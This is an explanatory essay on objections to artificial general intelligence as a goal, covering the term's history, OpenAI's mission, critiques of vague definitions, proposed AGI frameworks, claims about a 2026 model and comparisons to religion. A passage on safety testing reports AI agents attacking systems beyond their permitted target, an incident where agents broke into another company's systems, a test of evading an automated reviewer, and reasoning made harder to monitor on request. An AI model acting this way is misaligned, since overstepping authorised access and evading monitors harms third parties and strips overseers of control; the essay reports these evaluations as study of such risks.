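# Objections to artificial general intelligence as a goal

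## What does it mean to make AGI a goal, and what kinds of objection are there?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, but several of the richest AI companies are working towards AGI, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has written it into its mission. People object to this goal for quite different reasons. Some think the idea is too vague to guide anyone. Others find it clear enough, but expect the machine to work and therefore think building it would be a mistake.

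### An old aim and a newer name

The aim goes back to the field's founding document, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. In it, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men spend two months of the following summer working on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of these that summer.

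Generality was part of the goal from the start. But the four proposers also divided the work into seven topics, including language, neural nets and a theory of how much computation a problem requires, and a researcher could spend a career on any of them without caring about the overall goal. According to IBM's history, over the following decades researchers made much more progress on machines for particular tasks, such as playing chess or helping with medical diagnosis, than on machines that think for themselves.

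A few dissidents kept the older ambition through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, one of the field's periodic slumps. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told the science journalist George Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that anyone who talked about real thinking machines in those years was considered a "nutcase". Goertzel popularized the term AGI but did not invent it. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he says that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 with the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew would cause trouble. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The obvious alternative was "strong AI", the term used by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Goertzel disliked it because it implied that everyone else's systems were "weak", and because the philosopher John Searle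 had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel recalls that the book came out in 2005, while IBM dates it to 2007.

Mark Gubrud, a physicist at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons. He meant systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Hardly anyone noticed. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, he said in an online discussion around 2005 that the term was his, and the others looked it up and found that he was right.

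Goertzel has never claimed much for the phrase "artificial general intelligence." He writes that no real intelligence is totally general, and that outside abstract mathematics nobody has a wholly clear idea of what "intelligence" means. His group chose the phrase as a title to set its ambition apart from the rest of the field, not as a specification an engineer could test a machine against.

Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis in 2010. That August, Hassabis spoke at a conference on San Francisco Bay about approaches to building AGI. A profile carried by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him stalling just before he said "AGI", as though he had only then realised what he was about to say in public.

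### What OpenAI says it is for

OpenAI made AGI a corporate commitment in its April 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This mission does not strictly require OpenAI to build AGI. The company writes that it will try to do so directly, but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others do so. If a safety-conscious rival comes close first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) omitted this qualification and described the mission as developing such systems.

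The charter definition is about paid work. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning the economy. Huxiu's columnist lists other definitions, including one from François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, who ties AGI to how efficiently a system learns, and one from DeepMind, which looks for a profile of cognitive abilities. These conditions differ, so a machine that can do most paid work after an enormous amount of training could still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard.

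In 2026 OpenAI kept the mission but talked about it less. In April its chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the mission in *Our principles* but used "AGI" only twice, compared with twelve times in the charter. Euronews (2026) was only half right to interpret this as a retreat, with AGI now just one part of the company's wider rollout of AI. In June Altman and Pachocki (2026) set out three current goals in *Built for broad benefit*: an automated AI researcher, with AI systems doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028; faster economic growth with widely shared gains; and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They also wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. OpenAI (2026) repeated the original mission in a policy agenda that month, and the wording was unchanged in late November.

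The role of the term "AGI" inside OpenAI has changed more. A contract with Microsoft once gave it legal and financial consequences. In September, according to Huxiu, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters that the term no longer affected that agreement and had become more of a concept for the company's mission and spirit.

### AGI and superintelligence

A superintelligence is a machine far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Musser separates it from AGI by treating generality and level of intelligence as two dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots, were general but barely articulate. On this view, AGI is mainly about generality, and superintelligence adds a higher level of intelligence. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to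 superintelligence because they saw no reason for machines to stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

In ordinary use, people conflate AGI with superintelligence. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained to Musser that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence, or something about souls and consciousness. Euronews, in its article on OpenAI's principles, spelled out the abbreviation as "artificial general superintelligence".

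Companies and governments increasingly speak of superintelligence outright. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), their proposal would require a developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman also write that if building superintelligence meant that people lost control of their future, OpenAI would prefer not to build it at all.

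OpenAI now agrees on the principle with critics who fear machines beyond human control, though they may still disagree about whether the company can be trusted to apply it. A limit on superintelligence does not address the concerns of critics who think that even human-level machines would do harm, for instance by taking most people's work.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

People disagree about whether AGI already exists, and a good deal of the disagreement is about what words mean. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Huxiu's columnist credits it with working alone for days on tasks that span several trades and with producing mathematical proofs that software can check. Brockman suggested at the launch that people may come to date the creation of AGI to about this time, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that it "has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating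 Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test, and the researchers in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavy optimisation of prompts. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of that time were already general. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks that a truly general system would learn better than people do from far less reading, and that no current system does. In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced what he described as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made in collaboration with the company's model Claude, and Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions, a task that most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice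 (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

### Three things that "goal" can mean

When critics attack AGI "as a goal", they may be attacking a company's mission, a research field's organising aim, or a society's project.

AGI can be a company's mission, which tells employees and investors what the company is for. The mission can be lofty because the company also sets nearer targets, such as OpenAI's automated researcher of 2028. AGI can also be a research field's organising aim. Some critics call this a north-star goal, a single distant aim that guides what the whole field works on. Goertzel's circle wanted AGI to play this role in AI when the circle had no product and no claim on anyone's money. AGI becomes a society's project when a country gives it land, electricity, public money or legal leeway, and accepts the disruption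 along the way.

OpenAI's mission was set by a company, but it is a project for society because it concerns all of humanity. Altman partly concedes this difficulty in the April principles, where he writes that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone and that democratic processes should play a part. The November statement makes its own division, into commercial, national and human perspectives on AI development, but it leaves out science as a field, which has its own reasons for choosing one problem over another.

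An objection to AGI as a goal can apply to some of those who hold it and not to others. Vagueness, for example, is a bigger problem for a research field than for a company. A company can live with a vague mission as long as its product plans have dates, but researchers who cannot say what would count as AGI cannot tell whether a new result brings them closer to it. Similarly, the complaint that nobody asked the public is a serious objection to a society's project, or to a company that acts as though it were running one, but it carries almost no weight against a few researchers emailing one another about a book title.

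### Sorting the objections

The objections also differ in what they claim, and therefore in what would count as an answer.

| The goal is... | What the critic claims | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear | Nobody can say what would count as AGI, so nobody can steer by it | A definition that people share and can test machines against |
| Unreachable | No machine can do this, or none of the present kind can | A machine that does it |
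| Harmful | Success would hurt people or take their future out of their hands | Good grounds to expect that people keep control and share the gains |
| Wrongly motivated | People pursue AGI out of something like religious faith, or from an ugly ideology | Reasons for the goal that stand without the faith or the ideology |
| Wasteful | The same money, talent and energy would do more good elsewhere | A fair comparison with the alternatives |

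Progress in AI affects these objections differently. Each more capable model is evidence against the objection that AGI is unreachable, and if anything makes the objection that it would be harmful more pressing. It does not affect objections to the builders' motives. A critic who shows that the builders hold objectionable views still needs a further argument to show that AGI itself is objectionable. Even building AGI successfully would not settle whether the project was wasteful, because that depends on whether the result was worth the resources used.

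Many complaints about the AI industry concern the method or speed of pursuing AGI rather than the goal itself. A rough test is to ask whether the critic would still object if AGI arrived in fifty years by some other technique. François Chollet would not, because he wants AGI. In an interview described in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he called large language models a dead end and complained that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years.

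Objections to speed are common among people who are building AGI and still hold it as a goal. In its charter, OpenAI was already worried about a late race with no time for safety precautions. Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could, among other things, slow frontier development when society needs time to catch up. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost".

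An objection that is formally about method can still rule out the goal in practice. This happens when a critic says that developers should build AGI only by a method that keeps it under human control, but also believes that no such method exists or ever will. OpenAI's November promise about superintelligence has the same structure, because how much it forbids depends entirely on whether anyone can meet its condition.

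## Is AGI defined well enough to be aimed at?

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) makes the most thorough case that AGI is too vague to serve as a goal. Its sixteen authors include researchers at universities and at companies such as Google and Hugging Face. In this position paper, published at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, they describe six "traps" that keep a research community from choosing its goals well. They find the same traps elsewhere in AI research, and claim only that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

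### The six traps

People fall into the *illusion of consensus* when they use the same word and assume they share a goal. Two men who run OpenAI, whose mission is about AGI, provided an example around the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, Sam Altman reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before Greg Brockman said he believed Astra met the bar for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't regard disagreement itself as a fault, and they cite work on privacy, another contested idea, which argues that disagreement is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. Disagreement does harm when people don't notice it, because then nobody asks which of the competing goals is worth having.

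*Supercharging bad science* is the charge that a vague goal leaves researchers unable to say which result would prove them wrong. The paper's example is a claim that a model had shown "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context, which may have little to do with human imagination. A newer example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra at 99.9% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models were tested under different conditions. Astra had software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests, and Sol did not. Under Sol's conditions, Astra scored 62.7%.

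OpenAI mentioned Astra's setup in a footnote, though it knew how much the setup mattered, having published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) five weeks earlier. Still, people misreport scores in fields unrelated to AGI, and the jump from 7.8% to 62.7% is very large. The vagueness of AGI causes a problem later, when someone takes a high score on a set of games as evidence that general intelligence has arrived.

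Researchers *presume value-neutrality* when they present a political or ethical choice as a technical one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give the example of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence", which measures how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments, regardless of whether the goals are good.

In a *goal lottery*, luck or money determines what a field works on. Neural networks spent decades out of favour while the AI industry invested in expert systems, and they came back partly because the available computer hardware happened to suit them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that OpenAI's charter definition, with its focus on economically valuable work, is another case of commercial incentives determining the goal. But AGI's defenders can also use the history of neural networks, because the few people who kept working on AGI in the 1990s were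 losing a goal lottery too. If the lesson is that a field should pursue several goals, AGI has a claim to be one of them.

*Generality debt* is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers take on generality debt when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. The word "general" makes this easy, because machine-learning researchers use it in at least eight senses, from the number of tasks a model can do to whether its performance surprises people. OpenAI's Astra seems to be an example, a single model with uses ranging from making slides to breaking into well-defended software. At launch, the public version refused the more advanced security work, and OpenAI was still deciding who should get wider access. OpenAI also admitted that its safety checks sometimes block legitimate work.

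The last trap, *normalized exclusion*, is about who gets to choose the goal. The paper cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement in 2023 under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. The two companies therefore decided between themselves what would count as a technology meant to benefit all of humanity. A profit figure is about as clear as a definition of AGI can be, but hardly anyone else would have chosen it.

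### Why a definition of AGI is also a choice

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of AGI can avoid value judgements, because "intelligence" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. "Healthy" is another thick concept. A doctor who calls a patient healthy describes the patient's body, but also relies on a view about which bodily conditions are good to have. Similarly, calling behaviour intelligent partly describes it and partly expresses approval. Anyone who designs an intelligence test has to decide which abilities should count, and measurement can't settle that question.

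Psychologists have argued for a century about what general intelligence is. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and many researchers summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*. Critics reply that the pattern could have many different causes, and that the factor depends on which tests researchers include.

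Defining AGI also means judging which technology is worth building, and *Unsocial Intelligence* finds this judgement in one definition after another. Defining AGI as outperforming people at economically valuable work excludes work that nobody pays for. Some definitions leave out physical tasks, but the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, so a laboratory aiming at his test has to build robots. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Those models still got sums and facts wrong, so the two men were treating arithmetic and accuracy as less important than, say, translation.

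On Legg and Hutter's account, a machine can be highly intelligent while pursuing any goal, even a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that intelligence might instead include the ability to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing. A developer who adopted that definition would be trying to build a very different product, a machine that can object to its instructions.

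Choosing a definition of AGI can involve a judgement about what people ought to build. A defender could reply that a definition is only a convention, like the metre, and that using it commits nobody to anything. *Unsocial Intelligence* tests this reply on "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind framework meant to provide a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. The best yardstick for one of these purposes may be a poor yardstick for another. The framework's makers also made such a judgement when they sensibly criticised a rival definition, which requires a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million, partly because building towards it might create safety risks.

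None of this makes AGI impossible to aim at. Medicine has done well enough with "health" as a goal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say they don't see the value judgements as a flaw. But a company that announces it is building AGI hasn't yet said which abilities it has chosen or why, and further research into intelligence won't settle either question.

### Can anyone test a universal system for safety?

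A more practical objection comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, in a 2024 paper whose wider charge concerns the ideology of AGI's builders. As an argument about engineering, it has three steps:

1. To show that a system is safe, engineers have to test it under stated operating conditions.
2. A universal system, one meant to learn and act in any environment, has no stated operating conditions.
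3. So engineers cannot show that a universal system is safe.

A lift illustrates the first step. An inspector knows what to test because the lift has a maximum load and a fixed shaft, but wouldn't know where to start with a machine meant to work in "any environment". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who use the argument in their discussion of generality debt, conclude more cautiously that such a system is hard to test.

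The second step applies only to the broadest descriptions of AGI. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work, which covers a huge range of conditions but not every possible one. The first step is also too strong if it means that engineers learn nothing without a full list of conditions. They can look for particular kinds of failure across many settings, as developers of general-purpose models already do.

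OpenAI ran several such tests on Astra. In one, it gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task and checked whether they attacked anything beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, did this 48% of the time, and Astra never did. In a second test, OpenAI chose computer tasks likely to provoke misbehaviour. Astra's rate of bad outcomes was 2.4%, against 22% for Sol. In a third, Astra could finish its task only by evading the automatic reviewer that can block its actions. OpenAI had made the reviewer possible to evade, but Astra made no attempt to do so.

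These are real tests of a very general system, so the argument fails if "cannot show" means that nobody can gather any evidence. But the same launch page partly supports Gebru and Torres. OpenAI says it built the hacking test in light of the Hugging Face incident, in which its own agents broke into another company's systems. It therefore learned about an important operating condition from an accident. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's when testers asked the model to evade monitoring, which makes failures outside the tests harder to spot.

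Most of these figures come from the developer. Outside evaluators complained to Live Science that opaque testing made it hard to tell how reliable Astra is. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US government's review before release is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

The argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that it is much easier to show by testing that a general system is dangerous than that it is safe, and that this gap grows with the number of uses the system has. This gives developers a reason to say which uses they have tested and to be careful about the others. It counts against AGI itself only to someone who thinks that nobody should release a system without testing it for nearly everything it can do, a standard that today's chatbots already fail.

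### Would a better definition solve the problem?

If the trouble is vagueness, the natural remedy is a more precise definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat this as the main alternative to their own view, and their leading example is the DeepMind framework. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Legg and colleagues, 2023) compares nine earlier definitions and sets out principles for a better one. Under these principles, a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. It should cover mental tasks, including learning new skills, but need not cover physical ones. The tasks should be ones that people value in real life, and a system should qualify if it can do them, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

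Morris and colleagues propose five levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. An "Emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. "Skilled" means having the relevant skill, so an AI's English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are fluent in English. "Expert" and "Exceptional" raise the standard from the median to the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. In September 2023 they rated the best language models as Emerging.

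The levels of AGI proposed by Morris and colleagues deal well with the illusion of consensus. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who thought that AGI had arrived in 2023, were talking about the Emerging level, while OpenAI's charter fits the Exceptional level better, so the two claims only seemed to conflict. But the framework leaves open which tasks count and how many make "most". Morris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign a system to a level unambiguously without a standard set of tasks.

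*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its thirty-three authors include the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. To make the definition measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups based on about a century of test results. The paper adapts human tests for ten abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

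| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

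Researchers can use this definition. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and researchers learn much more from that than from hearing that neither was AGI. The definition also describes types of task rather than listing fixed questions, so a grader can use new examples and catch a company that has trained its model on the test.

The equal weights are harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would collect nine points for its speed, and asks whether anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this. They accept that other weightings could be reasonable, that even a system with 90 points could have a kind of amnesia, and that evaluators should report the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional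 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves out autonomous action but does not state whether a system may pass if it performs only when prompted. In May 2026 Google published another framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which has a new taxonomy of human abilities but still describes the subject as lacking empirical grounding.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

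Whether Astra counts as AGI depends on the definition. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig define AGI by breadth. A system should handle many topics, tasks and languages, work with more than text, and follow instructions. They thought the models of 2023 met this standard, and Astra is more capable than any of those, so it is AGI by their definition.

OpenAI's charter sets a higher bar. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides it into two conditions, breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing each step. Astra has moved furthest on autonomy. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes a task, while Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. Those are good results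 for a machine, but they don't compare it with the people who do these jobs. The charter requires outperforming people at *most* valuable work, so its conditions remain unproven. OpenAI seems to agree, at least formally. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, reports that the company does not officially call Astra AGI, although Brockman personally thinks "we're there".

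Astra probably doesn't meet the definition of AGI from Hendrycks and colleagues, because of its memory. OpenAI says that Astra can keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work when its working context fills up. Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds like this "capability contortions", because they use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. A lenient grader might count the notes, but a strict one would give Astra few or no points for storing memories, and it could then score little more than 90 even if it were perfect at everything else.

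Astra gets a "yes", a "not shown" and a "probably not" from people who could agree on every fact about what it can do.

ARC Prize, which created the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, had more reason than most to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Before the benchmark's launch, it expected models to remain less efficient than people, since a model might solve a game but need many more moves to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this expectation was wrong. With OpenAI's preferred setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels.

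ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them often lacks. It also thinks a real AGI should manage the games under the standard conditions, where Astra scored 62.7%. It had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not changing its standard in response to the result. Mike Knoop, one of its founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

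This episode counts against the charge that pursuing AGI must produce bad science. A definition of AGI led to a prediction, an experiment refuted it, and the researchers acknowledged this. But ARC Prize's definition is better for guiding research than for establishing that AGI has been achieved, because no finite set of games could show that a system can learn *any* human skill. The organisation therefore has to keep devising harder tests for as long as it can find things that people do easily and machines don't.

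When Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed, without defining AGI, that it had arrived, Marcus objected that Huang was trying to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and judged that Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. His complaint is fair, but this was at least the third standard he had put his name to. In 2022 he proposed five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and in 2025 he signed the definition with ten abilities, which leaves out physical skills.

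### The authors' rebuttal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that better definitions help. They credit the DeepMind levels with easing the illusion of consensus, and they say they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still give three reasons for dropping AGI as the field's main goal.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" begins by noting that people often want a north-star goal to give the whole field one unifying vision. It recommends instead that the field pursue many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. This conflicts with making AGI the single goal of AI research, but not with pursuing a well-defined AGI as one goal among many, and the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues is more specific than most goals in the field.

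Their second reason is about hype. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound like good things to have more of, so people project their hopes and fears onto AGI however carefully a researcher defines it. I think the events of September 2026 support this. When Astra launched, the five levels had been public for almost three years and the ten abilities for nearly one. Brockman and Huang could have used either but didn't, and a better definition makes no difference to how people talk about AGI unless they choose to use it.

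Finally, they suggest that if AI researchers must have one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings. As a definition, this is even vaguer than AGI. They defend it by pointing to established methods for checking whether a technology meets the needs of particular people, such as patients or scholars. Those methods work for one group at a time. When a system helps employers but harms their staff, someone has to decide whose benefit counts, and the paper relies on democratic deliberation for that decision.

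### Other vague goals

Science has often done well with goals that nobody could define exactly, such as "cure cancer". Cancer is a large family of diseases, and it isn't clear what a cure for all of them would be. Yet the goal has helped to raise money and recruit scientists, and the work it inspires can be rigorous because researchers test narrower questions, such as whether patients with a particular tumour live longer on one drug than on another. A treatment for one kind of leukaemia is worth having even if no other cancer is ever cured.

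Some AGI research solves definite problems, such as giving a model a working long-term memory, and the results are useful whether or not AGI ever arrives. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't oppose unifying goals in principle. They allow, for example, that a strong consensus may be crucial for collective action on the climate crisis.

AGI differs from the cancer goal because people don't agree on what counts as improvement. Almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths from cancer would be better, so even a vague goal gives people a shared direction. There is no such agreement that a more general machine is better than a narrower one, or that a machine able to do more people's jobs is better than one that helps them do those jobs. Researchers can define AGI for an experiment, as Hendrycks and colleagues and ARC Prize have done, but a definition doesn't explain why the field should pursue it.

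## Does the pursuit of AGI work like a religion?

Many critics explain the pursuit of AGI as a kind of faith. In RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, calls the futurist beliefs behind the race "incredibly religious" and says they have more influence than most of the world's religions. People who make this comparison usually run several claims together:

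- People who build AGI talk about it in religious words.
- Their groups behave like religious groups, with rituals, leaders and sects.
- Belief in AGI gives them what other people get from religion, such as a purpose in life or comfort about death.
- Their ideas descend historically from religious ideas.

Any of these could be true without the others. Football fans chant together but don't look to their club for life after death, and a programmer could put all her hopes in AGI without ever meeting another believer.

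### What would make it a religion

Scholars define religion in two broad ways. One, the substantive definition, goes by what people believe. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in "spiritual beings". In 1966 another anthropologist, Melford Spiro, preferred "superhuman beings", meaning beings more powerful than people, who can help or harm them and whom people can influence through ritual or good conduct.

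A functional definition identifies a religion by what it does for people. The theologian Paul Tillich described faith as a person's "ultimate concern", what matters most to them. The sociologist Émile Durkheim emphasised the shared beliefs and rites that bind people into a moral community. A religion in this sense doesn't need a god. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) recounts that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", wrote in 1904 that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He meant that eugenics could guide people in matters of government and sex, as religion does.

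Evidence about rituals, communities and personal needs could show that the pursuit of AGI is a religion in the functional sense. Religious vocabulary isn't enough to meet either definition. Descent from religious ideas isn't enough either, because an idea can lose all its religious content over time. Many European universities began as church institutions, but a chemistry degree from one of them isn't religious.

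The pursuit of AGI meets the substantive definition only if people believe in a superhuman being. Human-level AGI isn't one, so the only candidate is superintelligence. Most people who expect superintelligence think it doesn't exist yet and that engineers will have to build it. Epstein's teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, used to joke that he had always said there was no God but had never said there wouldn't be one in the future. Tylor's definition excludes a future machine made of chips and code, but Spiro's might include it if believers think they can already win its favour.

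### Religious words

Religious vocabulary is easy to find in talk about AI. According to AP News' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025), Sam Altman has called OpenAI's technology a "magic intelligence in the sky", and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, says that AI "really is godlike". The German essay *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird*, published by taz, cites Elon Musk's remark that with AI we are summoning a demon, alongside the investor Peter Thiel's talk of the Antichrist.

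These people mean different things. Hinton is warning the public about a danger. In AP News' *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025), he predicts that religion "will be in trouble" if people create other beings, which suggests that he does not treat AI as a religion himself. Thiel is a Christian, and his mentions of the Antichrist draw on that religion. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was distancing himself from others in the industry when he said that people who talk about building "one true AI" sound almost as if they think they are creating God. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, also attacks the "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God.

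Journalists add religious words of their own. AP News compares Hinton to a "modern-day prophet" and describes sceptical chief executives as not yet "converted". But journalists also use religious words for things that nobody worships, such as the Higgs boson, which newspapers called the "God particle" for years.

### Chants, churches and sects

Religious behaviour is better evidence than religious vocabulary, and the most famous example comes from OpenAI. In 2023 The Atlantic reported, based on conversations with ten current and former employees, that the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever had made "feel the AGI" his refrain and led staff in chanting it at the 2022 holiday party. At a retreat for the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI whose goals had gone wrong. Three of the employees said he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader. Gravestein quotes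 this passage in a newsletter on AI as religion. The taz essay says that Sutskever saw *himself* as a spiritual leader, which goes beyond what the three employees told The Atlantic.

A chant at an office party is weak evidence of religion. Walmart's staff have performed a company cheer since the 1970s, and people generally see it as a management technique. The effigy is stranger, because it turned a belief about good and evil machines into a ritual. Sutskever was also serious about the belief, and in 2024 he left OpenAI and co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. But the reports are much better evidence of what he believed than of what the people chanting along believed, since they may have just been enjoying a party.

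Anthony Levandowski, a Google engineer who made a fortune from self-driving cars, openly set out to found a religion. Epstein tells the story in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from his book *Tech Agnostic*. Levandowski registered Way of the Future with the American tax authorities as a church devoted to the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on AI. In 2017 he told Wired that something a billion times smarter than the smartest human would effectively be a god. He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, about $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was restarting it and that a "couple thousand people" had joined him.

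Anthony Levandowski's church, Way of the Future, shows that someone can worship AI in the full substantive sense. It is weak evidence about the companies building AGI, because Levandowski worked on self-driving cars and had few followers, even by his own count.

Epstein thinks a more influential belief community has formed around Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. In it, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible and could do more if it existed sooner. To give people today a reason to hurry, it resolves to torture everyone who heard about it and failed to help build it. This fits Spiro's definition of religion well, because the superintelligence is superhuman, it punishes people, and they can influence it by how they behave.

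Epstein doesn't show that many people believe in the Basilisk, though. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, banned discussion of it and said it had caused psychological damage to some readers. Those readers evidently took the idea seriously, but fearing an argument doesn't make them a religious community.

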